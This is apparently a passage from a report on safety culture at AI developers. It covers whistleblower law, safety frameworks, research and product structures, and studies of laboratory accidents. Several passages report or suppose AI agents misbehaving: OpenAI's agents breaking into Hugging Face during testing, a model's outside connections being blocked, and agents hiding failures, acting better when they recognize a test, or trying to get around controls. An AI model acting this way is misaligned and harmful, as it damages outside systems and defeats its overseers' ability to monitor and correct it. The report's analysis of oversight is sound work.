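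Wang's case differs from the other two. She says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. ASRS would normally protect a pilot who reported an honest mistake so promptly. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not a problem, so it is unclear what the problem was.

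Korbak wants clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic has something like this. It tells employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architecture. Staff can follow such a rule without guessing what is allowed. But the three researchers' warnings were about architecture, so an Anthropic employee with the same worry could not fully explain it to METR.

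The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would withdraw from outside oversight. In a letter to its safety bodies, they urged the company to keep its promise to let in third-party monitors (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this falls short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. Still, the agreements suggest that OpenAI is not withdrawing from outside oversight entirely.

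### What the law protects

SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who disclose serious dangers, if those employees are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage.

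The employee may report the problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct it. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also send monthly updates to anyone who reports through the internal channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

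These protections are substantial but leave two gaps. First, outside evaluators are not among the listed recipients, so this part of the law would not cover even a grave warning sent to METR. It might cover the three researchers' warnings to their own managers, if those met the standard of danger. Second, the law protects only disclosures of extreme danger, and a reporting culture depends on reports of small problems. Tom's two blocked connections would hardly count as a specific and substantial danger, even though other teams could learn from them.

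### Promises about culture

Companies make their most formal safety promises in frontier safety frameworks, the policies that link test results to safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 of them. All 12 include some form of accountability, such as oversight by a board or outsiders. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

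The companies score much lower when raters assess how firm and specific their promises are. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company got 0 percent for a practice it never mentioned and 10 percent for one it barely acknowledged, and "we may consider" counted for less than "we will".

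Overall scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The median governance score was 20 percent. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. No company scored above 10 percent for ways of finding kinds of risk it had not already listed. This matters for assumption 2, that people can list the main hazards in advance. Eight of the 12 companies reportedly scored 10 percent or less for risk culture in the December 2025 rating.

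A score that low means the framework says little or nothing about culture. The company may still have a good culture, or may describe it in documents that Stelling and colleagues chose to exclude, such as research papers. They set a demanding standard and acknowledge that reasonable raters could disagree. All of them worked at SaferAI, which helped G42 write its framework, and G42 came third. They published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them for bias.

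The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Measure 8.3 commits companies that sign the safety chapter to promote a "healthy risk culture" and lists signs of one: leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff, staff can challenge decisions about risk, and those who assess risks have enough independence and no incentive to play them down. The list also includes telling staff each year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against people who give the authorities information about serious risks.

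Two of the other signs are closer to evidence of behaviour. The first is that anonymous surveys find that staff know how to raise concerns and are comfortable doing so. The second is that staff use internal reporting channels and the company acts on their reports. A company can't satisfy either by writing a better policy. It could publish the results without revealing anything about its models, so commercial secrecy would be a poor excuse for withholding them.

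OpenAI reports that the working time its researchers documented on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026, with faster growth after the Hugging Face attack. Activity figures like this are better evidence than a statement that safety comes first, because staff time costs money. But they don't show whether managers changed any plans because of what the researchers found, or whether the researchers felt free to report bad news.

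A written promise is most useful when it is specific enough for outsiders to notice a breach. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, so Stelling and colleagues could point out that it released Grok 4 without a model card. They also found that Grok 4 exceeded capability thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and that xAI left those thresholds out of the final version. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy they had rated and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Without the older versions, a reader would not know that either company had once promised more.

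California's SB 53 now gives these promises some legal force by allowing fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also to make them vague, because a promise like "we may consider pausing" is almost impossible to violate. Regulators could discourage vagueness by requiring every framework to state who can stop a training run and what result would require them to stop it.

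## Case studies of how AI developers divide research from product

When AI developers write a framework that specifies who can stop a training run, they must choose among researchers, the people who sell the results, and someone who answers to neither group. Developers have divided research from product in different ways and have often changed the division. Management scholars have studied such divisions for decades, but mostly to learn what makes companies successful rather than safe.

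### Exploration and exploitation

The organization theorist James March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, distinguished exploration, which includes search, experimentation and discovery, from exploitation, which includes refinement, production and efficiency. A company needs both, but they compete for the same money and staff. Companies tend to favour exploitation because its returns come sooner, are more certain and are easier to trace to a cause. A company that learns from its results will therefore drift towards what it already does well, even if something else would serve it better.

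Like exploration, safety research has uncertain and distant benefits, and many of them go to people outside the company. A manager who allocates staff according to visible results may understaff it without intending to.

March also simulated an organization whose 50 members held beliefs about 30 facts. The organization had an official view, which it improved by learning from members who knew more than it did, while the members gradually adopted that view. The organization ended up knowing the most when it learned quickly from its members and they adopted its view slowly, because members who conformed at once had nothing left to teach it. This is a toy model, but it suggests that a developer that hires thousands of people and quickly teaches them its official view on risk may lose doubts it needs to hear.

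In 1996 Michael Tushman and Charles O'Reilly called companies ambidextrous if they could manage both gradual and revolutionary change. In *The Ambidextrous Organization*, O'Reilly and Tushman (2004) later favoured putting exploratory work in separate units with their own processes and culture. A close-knit senior team connects these units to the rest of the company. Scholars call this structural ambidexterity. In the rival form, contextual ambidexterity, individuals divide their time between current work and new possibilities. Gibson and Birkinshaw (2002), in *Contextual Determinants of Organizational Ambidexterity*, argue that managers can't order people to do this well but can encourage it through a mix of discipline, ambitious goals, support and trust.

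O'Reilly and Tushman use *USA Today* to show why separate units need to be connected at the executive level. In 1995 the newspaper set up an online service on a different floor with its own staff. Its head sat on the executive team, but the other executives saw her unit as a competitor and gave it little help. The unit ran short of cash and began losing talented people. In 2000 the publisher kept the online, print and television units separate but had their heads meet every day and tied executives' bonuses to growth in all three.

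### What researchers measured

O'Reilly and Tushman compared 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation. More than 90 percent of the 15 attempts in ambidextrous structures succeeded, compared with a quarter of the seven in existing departments and none of the other 13. An attempt counted as a success if it did well commercially or the company applied what it had learned. But companies chose their own structures, and managers may have put the most promising projects in ambidextrous ones.

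Gibson and Birkinshaw surveyed 4,234 people in 41 business units of ten multinational companies. The version they published in 2004, *The Antecedents, Consequences, and Mediating Role of Organizational Ambidexterity*, reports 4,195. They grouped the units by alignment (whether management systems support the same goals) and adaptability (whether those systems respond quickly to change), then compared the groups' performance on a seven-point scale.

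| Group of business units | Performance when managers rated everything | Performance when junior staff rated alignment and adaptability |
|---|---|---|
| High on both | 4.60 | 4.13 |
| Average on both | 4.10 | 4.11 |
| Mainly adaptable | 3.74 | 3.88 |
| Mainly aligned | 3.21 | 3.41 |

A cheerful manager tends to rate everything highly, which probably inflated the differences in the first column. With junior staff's ratings, the gap between the top and bottom groups was about half as large, and the top two groups no longer differed significantly.

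The performance score combined four questions about whether the organization was achieving its full potential, satisfying customers and letting people do their best work, and whether staff were satisfied with its results. None was about safety. One of the five highest-rated units provided consulting services for a software company. A manager there said that speed made formal processes impossible and that "a lot of people are making unilateral decisions", which an accident investigator would see as a warning sign.

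Hill's (2023) bibliography *Organizational Ambidexterity* cites a 2013 meta-analysis that found ambidextrous organizations performed better overall, though most of the studies it combined covered a single moment or a few years. AI companies are going through abrupt change, and a later study of insurance companies found that staying highly ambidextrous hurt during such change, though it helped during gradual change.

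A few scholars have applied the idea of ambidexterity to safety. *The Safety Leadership Paradox* (Cowley and Denyer, 2016) argues that organizations have accidents partly because they fail to balance operational discipline with skilled improvisation. For *How to Enable Ambidexterity in Safety-Critical Software Development* (2024), Turner and Baxter found little evidence from practice, so they interviewed 19 managers and engineers at a company that writes air traffic software. The staff clearly did both exploration and exploitation, and described exploration slightly more often. Turner and Baxter did not measure whether this made the software safer. The engineers could presumably experiment with little danger because unfinished software does not guide aircraft, whereas an AI model may already be running commands on a computer before it is finished.

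### Four developers and their reorganizations

Until April 2023, Google had two main AI laboratories. Google Brain worked closely with the company's product teams, while DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, worked more independently of them. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, merged the two under DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and said this would speed up progress and help the company build systems more safely. The merged laboratory announced its first Gemini models that December. In 2024 Pichai moved responsible AI teams from Google's research division into the laboratory, followed by the team that builds the Gemini app.

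Hassabis therefore came to oversee the research, a major product and much of the safety work. Safety staff who work beside the model's builders can see problems earlier, and one executive can settle disputes quickly. But those staff also report to the person whose launch they may want to delay. The merger seems to have helped Google compete, but its effect on safety is unknown.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a separate unit, the Superalignment team, to work out how to control systems much more intelligent than people. Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led the team. OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by that date, over four years. If OpenAI's total computing power grew tenfold in that time, the promised amount would be 2 percent of the new total. A Bloomberg Opinion column in *Mint* describes the promise more broadly, as 20 percent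 of the company's computing power for safety research. *Fortune* later reported that the team never received what OpenAI had promised.

Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*, 2024). Sutskever had announced his own departure a few days earlier, and OpenAI folded the team into its wider research.

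Like *USA Today*'s first online unit, the Superalignment team had its own mission but depended for resources on executives with other priorities. Sutskever should have been its link to senior leadership, but he had voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 and was hardly visible after Altman returned. Leike was not a neutral witness, since he had lost an argument about priorities, but the report about the missing computing power supports his account. In October 2024 OpenAI also broke up its AGI readiness team, which Brundage had advised, and spread its members among other teams. This may have brought them closer to the work or left them without the only manager whose main job was to defend it.

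FAIR, a research laboratory at Meta, had operated at some distance from products since 2013 and published much of its research. In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, combined the company's AI work in a new division under Alexandr Wang, who had run a data-labelling company. Wang soon divided it into four groups: a small one for the most powerful models, and one each for FAIR, products and infrastructure. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs in the division but none in the small group. Yann LeCun, who had founded FAIR, announced the next month that he was leaving.

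March would probably have expected this, since open-ended research is the easiest kind to cut. Meta kept doing research, but it put more money into researchers who were scaling up a known method, which is closer to March's exploitation than to his exploration. An organization chart that separates "research" from "product" can therefore hide a more important difference, between work with fairly predictable results and work that may surprise the people doing it. The reorganization is weak evidence about whether Meta became safer, because the company changed its leaders, staff and goals all at once.

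Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). It now has more than 5,000 employees. Three former employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remains true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre. Five people are a small and possibly disgruntled sample, but rapid hiring would make the problem likely at any company. Newcomers who doubt the founders' beliefs could weaken their caution, but March's simulation suggests they could also correct the founders' mistakes.

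Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the close, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance its shareholders' interests against the public good. But experts told Boston 25 News that it has wide leeway in deciding how to measure that good (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). Sarah Kreps of Cornell University thinks the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

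Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared faster AI development to a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and can now go 200. He said Anthropic would drive at perhaps 90 and use the spare capacity to build the model properly. He chose these speeds to illustrate a policy, but METR estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, which would be 120 miles an hour in his analogy.

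### Counting safety staff

A Bloomberg columnist asked four developers how many people work on safety, and they declined to say. The business intelligence firm Glass.ai then searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. It identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3 percent of their more than 11,000 employees.

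Glass.ai used a broad definition, including people with generic job titles, temporary fellows and even participants in bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who find flaws). The columnist acknowledges that the count probably still misses some staff, because public data gives only a rough picture. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic objected that the figures were too low but did not provide their own, and xAI did not reply. Anthropic said the estimate of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the true number, because all its key teams do safety work.

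The objection is reasonable because a count of specialists can't measure contextual ambidexterity. If the other roughly 10,600 employees each spent two hours of a 40-hour week on safety, that would equal about 530 full-time staff, more than all the specialists Glass.ai found. But nobody outside the companies can check whether they do, and Gibson and Birkinshaw acknowledge that when people do both kinds of work, the work with immediate returns usually drives out the other. The companies could answer the objection by publishing hours, as OpenAI has begun to do.

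The right number also depends on the task. According to the column, about a dozen people did most of DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on protein folding, so a small group can make a major discovery. But reviewing every training run, reading agents' records and answering questions from thousands of colleagues takes more people than that, and 3 percent could easily be too few.

### Why safety review came at release

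Developers originally put their main safety review at the boundary between research and product because they expected users to cause the harm. OpenAI's delay of the full GPT-2, for example, was a precaution against misuse. A model like that could do very little on a company server while nobody was prompting it. Reviewers could consider what a malicious or vulnerable person might do with a finished model, then add filters or delay the release.

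The arrangement had two advantages. It satisfied assumption 5, that work becomes hazardous at a known point where someone has authority to stop it, because a release happens on a known date and needs a manager's approval. It also let researchers try thousands of small changes without asking permission for each. Requiring a full review for every parameter sweep would have taken a lot of time and prevented almost no harm.

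### How the hazard moved inside the company

The boundary between research and product stopped working as a safeguard once models could act, because a review at release comes too late to prevent harm during training and testing. During reinforcement learning, a model may now run code, search files or send requests over a network thousands of times before anyone evaluates it. To find out whether a model can misuse tools, evaluators have to give it those tools, and the test itself can cause harm if the barriers around it fail, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

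Internal deployment adds another route to harm. Suppose a developer lets its engineers use a new model in March and plans to release it in June. In the meantime, the model writes code for the company, including some of the code that trains its successor. If the model introduces a fault in that code in April, the June reviewers may examine the model carefully and approve it without looking at the code it wrote, and cancelling the release would not remove the fault.

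Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude had "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work. The 26 percent is a rough estimate because Anthropic made the ratings with its own models, which may share Claude's blind spots or misjudge how much a person contributed. Even if the true share were half as large, Claude would have led about an eighth of the research.

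NASA treated the space shuttle as operational while engineers were still learning how it behaved. AI developers may make the opposite mistake and call a system an experiment when it is already in operation. An agent that trains models, changes shared software and works overnight is part of the company's operations, whichever department runs it. A boundary based on what a model can do and access would be more useful than one based on department. Staff would review a run before the model first gets a tool, a network connection or permission to change shared code, and again whenever that access expands. Some researchers would also require a safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe enough, before certain training runs.

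### Who should be able to stop the work

On the day of the share sale, Amodei promised that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems". This is better than a promise that covers only release, but he still has to give somebody the power to keep it. Under Anthropic's scaling policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval to reports on catastrophic risk. Senior people are suited to such decisions, which take weeks, but they are badly placed to stop a training run in the middle of the night.

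Suppose 1,000 agents each take one action every ten seconds. If it takes an hour to find an executive and explain the problem, they will take 360,000 more actions in the meantime. The people watching a run therefore need the power to stop it, and some events must stop it automatically, without debate. If Tom's company had paused runs whenever the network blocked a connection to an outside computer, he would have learned of his near miss within minutes.

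A false alarm usually does little harm to a training run, because staff can save a copy of the model and resume from it. A six-hour stop delays a 60-day run by 0.4 percent, and ten of them delay it by two and a half days. Researchers may object that nervous colleagues would halt important work over nothing, but that delay is reasonable if even one of the ten alarms was real. Stopping a service that customers rely on is more disruptive, which is a reason to set a clear threshold rather than make everyone wait for an executive.

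Restarting a run is a harder decision than stopping it, since by then the team is behind schedule and has a theory about why the problem was harmless. The chief engineer at Chernobyl had ample authority and used it to approve disconnecting a safety system. A developer could let anyone on a project stop its run but require approval to restart from someone outside the project who has no stake in its schedule. This person should report to the board as well as to the chief executive, who now also has to consider the share price. This would work with a separate safety department or with safety staff inside each team. A company could test the arrangement by recording how often people stop work, how long they take to do so and what happens to them afterwards.

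### Models written for people

The organizational models also depend on the workers being human. Gibson and Birkinshaw's approach of support and trust works only if employees care how their managers treat them. Reason's just culture relies on staff who fear for their jobs and will report mistakes once they feel safe. An AI agent has no licence or salary to lose, so an amnesty gives it no obvious reason to be candid. Training might even teach it to hide failures if the people or programs scoring its work mark down reports that mention them.

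In March's simulation, an organization learned from members who disagreed with the official view, and it learned most when they were slow to change their minds. Copies of one model, by contrast, start with much the same beliefs, however they divide the work. If agents replace a varied group of researchers, the company may have fewer independent opinions even if it has more workers, and an error that one agent overlooks will probably get past the others too. Using models from different developers to check one another would help somewhat, though they may have learned from much of the same text.

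Some safety practices may be easier to apply to agents than to people. INSAG-4 asks workers to stop and think when a problem arises, and a developer can give an agent the same problem 1,000 times and count how often it stops. The developer can also record everything the agent does, much as British Airways scanned its flight recorders, instead of relying on the agent to report its own mistakes. But an agent may behave better when it recognizes a test, and records are useful only if somebody reads them or builds a reliable program to do so.

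Existing safety culture models still apply to the employees who assign an agent its task, choose its permissions and decide whether to believe its report. But developers can't assume that the agent itself will act in good faith, so they need to control it as they would powerful equipment that might also try to get around the controls. As agents take over more of the research, each employee will supervise more of it and have less time to notice that something looks wrong.

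## Studies of safety culture in laboratories with physical hazards

University chemistry and biology laboratories are the closest parallel to machine learning research among the exploratory research settings where social scientists have studied safety culture. Senior scientists choose their own problems, trainees do much of the work, and nobody can write a full procedure in advance for a new kind of experiment. The evidence is also firmer than most evidence on AI developers, because inspectors visit these laboratories and count the safety problems they find.

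### A fire in Los Angeles and an explosion in Texas

On 29 December 2008, Sheri Sangji, a 23-year-old technician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was using a syringe to transfer tert-butyllithium, which catches fire in air. Some of it spilled and set her synthetic sweater alight. She was not wearing a lab coat, and she died of her burns 18 days later.

According to *Rank Has Its Privileges* (Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey, 2022), university safety staff had inspected the laboratory two months earlier and told its head, Patrick Harran, that people there were not wearing lab coats. Nobody fixed the problem, and the safety staff did not go back to check. California's workplace safety agency concluded that Harran had "disregarded the open and obvious dangers". Prosecutors charged both Harran and the university, but dropped the case against the university in 2012 after it accepted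 responsibility for conditions in the laboratory. Harran reached an agreement in 2014 that included community service and a payment to a burn centre, and a court dismissed his charges in 2018 without a conviction.

The second accident happened at Texas Tech University on 7 January 2010. A graduate student lost three fingers and injured an eye when an explosive compound went off while he was breaking up clumps of it. His professors had set a limit of 100 milligrams per batch, but only by word of mouth. He and another student had made about 10 grams, a hundred times the limit, to have enough for all their tests in one batch.

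The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found in *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* (2011) that the research groups involved in the explosion had had two near misses since 2007. The university did not consistently record such events or share the lessons from them. Some professors thought safety inspections infringed their academic freedom. The government department that funded the research had set no safety conditions for it.

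In both cases somebody had identified the hazard in advance, as assumption 2 requires. Assumption 5 failed because UCLA's inspectors did not stop the work and nobody at Texas Tech checked how much of the compound the students made.

### What the National Research Council recommended

The National Research Council's *Safe Science* (2014) responded to laboratory accidents with recommendations for everyone from university presidents to students. Presidents should show that safety is a core value and pay for it, and universities should take on only research they have the resources to do safely. Researchers should analyse the hazards of an experiment before starting it and record the analysis in their laboratory notebooks. Universities should encourage people to report incidents and near misses without fear of punishment, and scientific societies should set up a shared anonymous system to collect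 the reports.

The boldest recommendation is that universities should consider a professor's contribution to safety culture when deciding on promotion, tenure (a permanent post) and pay. A scientist who ignores an inspector today usually loses nothing. If a bad safety record could keep her from being promoted, she would have a reason to read the inspector's report. But this would work only if the colleagues who vote on tenure took the record seriously, and they may care much more about her discoveries.

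### Six years at Eastern University

In *Governing the gap*, Huising and Silbey (2011) studied how laboratories put safety rules into practice. They and a team of ethnographers spent 2001 to 2007 at an American research university they call Eastern University, which had more than 500 laboratories. They attended meetings, worked in laboratories, interviewed staff and traced more than 30 questions about how to follow the rules.

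The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspected Eastern in 1999 and recorded more than 3,000 violations. The EPA and the university considered all but one minor. The serious one was that practices varied from laboratory to laboratory and nobody could say who was responsible for what. In a legal settlement, the university agreed to build a safety management system within five years.

The new system made scientists responsible for safety in their own laboratories. A coordinator in each department, sometimes shared with another department, inspected the laboratories and advised the scientists. The university's existing specialists in radiation, chemicals and biological hazards thought of the coordinators as unqualified subordinates and mostly ignored them. The checklists didn't help much either. One included a question about whether staff "appropriately" stored chemicals that were not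 in use, but did not define "appropriately" or "not in use".

One example of how the coordinators coped is their effort to find out what people could pour down a sink. Some scientists were emptying chemicals into small drains because they believed that equipment in the basement purified the waste. One coordinator called this "alchemy in the basement". The coordinators asked scientists, plumbers, other universities and a spouse, and studied building plans. They learned that one old building had once had a treatment plant and that several buildings from the 1960s had tanks of limestone chips to neutralize acid. Later renovations had removed some tanks and disconnected others. Scientists had learned the habit where it was safe, continued it in other buildings and taught it to their students.

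The coordinators then had a sticker put above the sinks, listing 11 kinds of substance that could go down any drain. The specialists objected, correctly, that no single rule could suit every laboratory and that this one would send more waste for collection than necessary. But the coordinators preferred a cautious rule that people would follow to a perfect one that only a specialist could apply.

Huising and Silbey believe that this approach requires unscheduled time, managers who let staff investigate freely, and an outside inspector who will return. The EPA did return, and in the seventh year it declared the university compliant, although some laboratories still broke some rules. Senior managers praised individual coordinators but did not notice that the coordinators depended on one another. Managers might therefore have ruined the coordinators' work by filling their spare hours to make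 it more efficient.

Eastern was a favourable case, with committed leaders and plenty of money, and the fieldwork can't separate the effect of the coordinators' efforts from that of the settlement. But the fieldwork does explain how people close part of the gap between a rule and daily practice, which a count of violations could not.

### Rank, money and violations

Basbug and colleagues used inspection records to study which scientists break safety rules. Their data cover 236 laboratories in nine departments of one large American university from 2006 to 2010. The inspectors used the same form throughout and recorded 5,057 violations, an average of 6.6 per laboratory per year. The violations ranged from untidiness to mismanaged chemical waste.

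Laboratories whose heads had tenure had more violations, but this difference disappeared once the researchers took funding into account.

| Factors taken into account | Extra violations per year if the head has tenure |
|---|---|
| None | 2.3 |
| Personal background, publications, laboratory size, department and year | 2.9 |
| The same factors and research funding | −0.8 (not statistically significant) |

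Basbug and colleagues consider their hypothesis about tenure confirmed, but the last row suggests that tenure mattered mainly because tenured scientists had more funding. Ten times as much funding was associated with about 1.5 more violations a year.

The study also compared each laboratory with itself over time, which controls for lasting differences between laboratories. More funding was still associated with more violations, but this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A richer laboratory may also have more equipment and chemicals for an inspector to find fault with. The study adjusts for the number of people and publications but doesn't directly measure how much hazardous work each laboratory did. It also counts violations rather than injuries.

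The 105 interviews with safety staff help explain how rank might have this effect. Staff said that some senior scientists avoided acting on a report by denying that the rules mattered, some by disputing that the inspector had found a real problem, and some by delegating the repair to a student or technician and taking no further interest. One professor said of problems that inspectors had found in the laboratory year after year, "I didn't think they were important". Another reacted angrily when an inspector who was not on the faculty e-mailed him a list of problems.

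Basbug and colleagues heard these accounts from only one side, since they did not interview the scientists about the inspections. They also stress that only a small share of the faculty behaved this way. But inspectors had good reason to feel powerless. A student responsible for safety can't order the head of the laboratory to change anything, and an inspector who finds the same fault twice can do little except report it again.

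### Why chemists and biologists differed

Silbey (2019), in *Why do laws need to be practical*, compares two departments at Eastern that handled similar hazards. The chemists mostly accepted the new safety rules as part of doing chemistry, while the biologists mostly saw them as an outside constraint that they could hand to someone else. Both departments eventually complied, which Silbey attributes to safety staff who let each department comply in its own way.

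She attributes the difference partly to history. For centuries, chemists have built laboratories to protect against fire and fumes, and they have long worked with an industry that wanted safety rules. Molecular biology is much younger, and its industry developed when regulation was unpopular. Biology laboratories also have permanent managers and technicians, while the chemistry laboratories relied on students and postdoctoral researchers who came and went.

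People often blame turnover for poor safety, since departing trainees take what they have learned with them. The drains at Eastern suggest that long-serving scientists can pass on dangerous habits too. The chemists accepted responsibility despite high turnover, perhaps because they had no permanent staff to delegate it to. This is a guess, since there are only two departments to compare.

Scientists also choose which rules to take seriously. *Co-opting regulation* (Evans and Silbey, 2022) draws on 17 months in a bioscience laboratory. According to Basbug and colleagues' summary of this research, scientists followed a rule strictly when it protected people, the environment, their experiments and trust among colleagues all at once. When only some of these were at risk, they decided case by case. Scientists are therefore much more likely to follow a safety rule that also protects the experiment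 than one that only slows it down.

### What laboratory workers report

In 2012 a University of California centre, which UCLA had founded after Sangji's death, worked with the publisher of *Nature* and a company that sells laboratory safety software to survey about 2,400 scientists. About 86 percent thought their laboratory was a safe place to work, but nearly half had been hurt at work, for example by an animal bite or by inhaling a chemical. Only about 60 percent had received training on the specific hazards they worked with. More than a quarter of junior researchers had been injured and had not reported it to their supervisor.

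*Nature*'s report on the survey gave no response rate, so the figures may not represent scientists in general. If a third of scientists had been injured and the injured were twice as likely to respond, the survey would find that half had been injured. But the bias would have to be very large to account for the unreported injuries. *A Review and Critique of Academic Lab Safety Research* (2020), by Dana Ménard and John Trant, cites surveys in which 25 to 38 percent of laboratory workers had been in an accident that they did not report to their supervisor.

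If people don't report their own injuries, they probably report even fewer near misses, which leave no injury to explain. Scientists can also believe that their laboratory is safe because most of its accidents are small and nobody adds them up. A survey that asks only whether people feel safe would therefore miss these incidents.

### What changed behaviour

There is little good evidence that any intervention made laboratories safer. Endocrine News reports that UCLA inspectors took off their protective gear to avoid carrying contamination between laboratories, and staff refused to let them in without it. The university's safety director was pleased. The story suggests that a clear new rule can give junior staff the confidence to challenge a visitor, but it is a single incident, told by the director in charge of the programme.

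The inspections that Basbug and colleagues studied gave scientists regular feedback, but in some laboratories the number of violations did not fall. But the safety staff said that a third letter, sent after repeated failures, always got results. It warned the scientist that the university would close the laboratory and tell the federal agencies that funded it. The university had never closed a laboratory over safety, although it had done so over financial misconduct and scientific fraud.

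Personal help also worked at least once. A department head kept failing to complete his online safety training, so a coordinator sat beside him for two hours while he did it. He learned about chemical waste and suggested improvements to how biological waste was handled. Few universities could afford to do this for everyone, but they may not need to if only a few scientists resist.

### Whether managers can install a safety culture

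Silbey (2009), in *Taming Prometheus*, objected to the way managers and engineers talk about safety culture. She found about 570 references to the term in newspapers and journals in the decade before 2000, and more than 2,250 between 2000 and 2007. She argued that many writers treat culture as a set of attitudes that managers can measure and improve, or as an organizational feature that managers can design. Both approaches tend to overlook conflicts of interest and differences in power, and can shift responsibility onto the workers with the least authority.

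One of her examples is the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, which killed 15 people. BP had tracked personal injuries such as slips and falls, and because these were declining, the company wrongly believed it was also controlling the risks of the refinery process. BP named workers' fatigue as a cause of the accident. An independent panel blamed the managers who had relied on routine overtime instead of hiring more people.

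The case supports her point about attitudes and injury rates but complicates her argument. The panel used the phrase "safety culture" more than 390 times, and used it to hold BP's board responsible. The concept does not have to place responsibility on workers, although managers who commission a survey of their workers' attitudes may find it convenient if it does.

Reason had defended the opposite view 12 years earlier. He sided with managers, who think a culture is something an organization has and can change, against social scientists, who think it is what an organization is. He granted that adults' values are very hard to change, but argued that an organization can change its practices and that better habits will follow. He also dealt with power to some extent, by advising that the people who collect reports be separate from those who can punish.

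But a reporting scheme gives an inspector no power over a professor who reads the report and ignores it. Silbey's fieldwork partly supports both sides. Eastern deliberately created new jobs and routines, and practice improved, as Reason would expect. But the improvement also depended on informal cooperation and on a regulator who could come back, not just on the written system. A designer who accepts Silbey's criticism can still build a programme, but should first ask who could ignore it without consequences.

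### How far the comparison with AI developers holds

At a frontier AI developer, a manager may be as reluctant to confront a star researcher who ignores safety staff as a university is to upset a professor with large grants. The manager can dismiss her, since companies do not give tenure, but may hold back if her method produced the best model and a rival would quickly hire her. Basbug and colleagues warn that private research firms may differ from universities, and nobody has done a similar count at an AI company.

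The status gap between researchers and safety staff may be smaller at AI developers, where many safety researchers have the same training as the people whose work they question. It is probably larger for the people who manage access permissions, keep logs and follow up on overdue training. If AI developers resemble Eastern, these people will know things that aren't in any safety framework, and senior staff will be slow to ask them.

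Colleagues who copy Tom's setup to another cluster may assume that the network rule that stopped his model protects them there too, just as the scientists in the story of the drains assumed that every basement had a tank. Developers can check this more easily, because software can test the network rules before every run, while at Eastern somebody had to go and look for the tank.

Laboratories with physical hazards differ most from AI research in who gets hurt and how much people know about the hazard. At UCLA and Texas Tech, the victims were doing the experiments, so they had a strong personal reason to be careful, but the accidents still happened. An AI researcher whose agent attacks another company's computers is unlikely to be injured. Biological laboratories are a better comparison in this respect because an infection can spread outside the building. In 2004 the SARS virus escaped from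 a laboratory in Beijing and infected nine people, one of whom died.

Chemists also usually know the dangers of what they are handling. The dangers of tert-butyllithium were well known long before Sangji's accident, and a biologist can look up the precautions for a known virus before opening the sample. AI developers often have to train a model before they can find out what it can do. The Texas Tech students were closer to the AI developers' position, since they were studying the properties of an explosive compound. But even they could have inferred much of the danger from its ingredients, and their professors had set a limit before the work began.

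Finally, outside inspectors can stop work in university laboratories. City inspectors once emptied a building at Eastern until staff had cleared its corridors, and scientists elsewhere begged the coordinators to keep it from happening to them. Frontier developers choose their own outside evaluators, and American law mostly requires developers to submit reports. Their safety staff can't yet tell a senior researcher who ignores a warning that an inspector who could close the laboratory will be back next year.

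## Trials of hazard review on AI development

The National Research Council wants chemists to analyse the hazards of an experiment in writing before they start it. In a hazard review, people do this more systematically, searching in a set order for ways the work could cause harm and then choosing controls. Engineers have used such reviews for decades, and researchers have recently tried some of them on AI. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without safety documentation.

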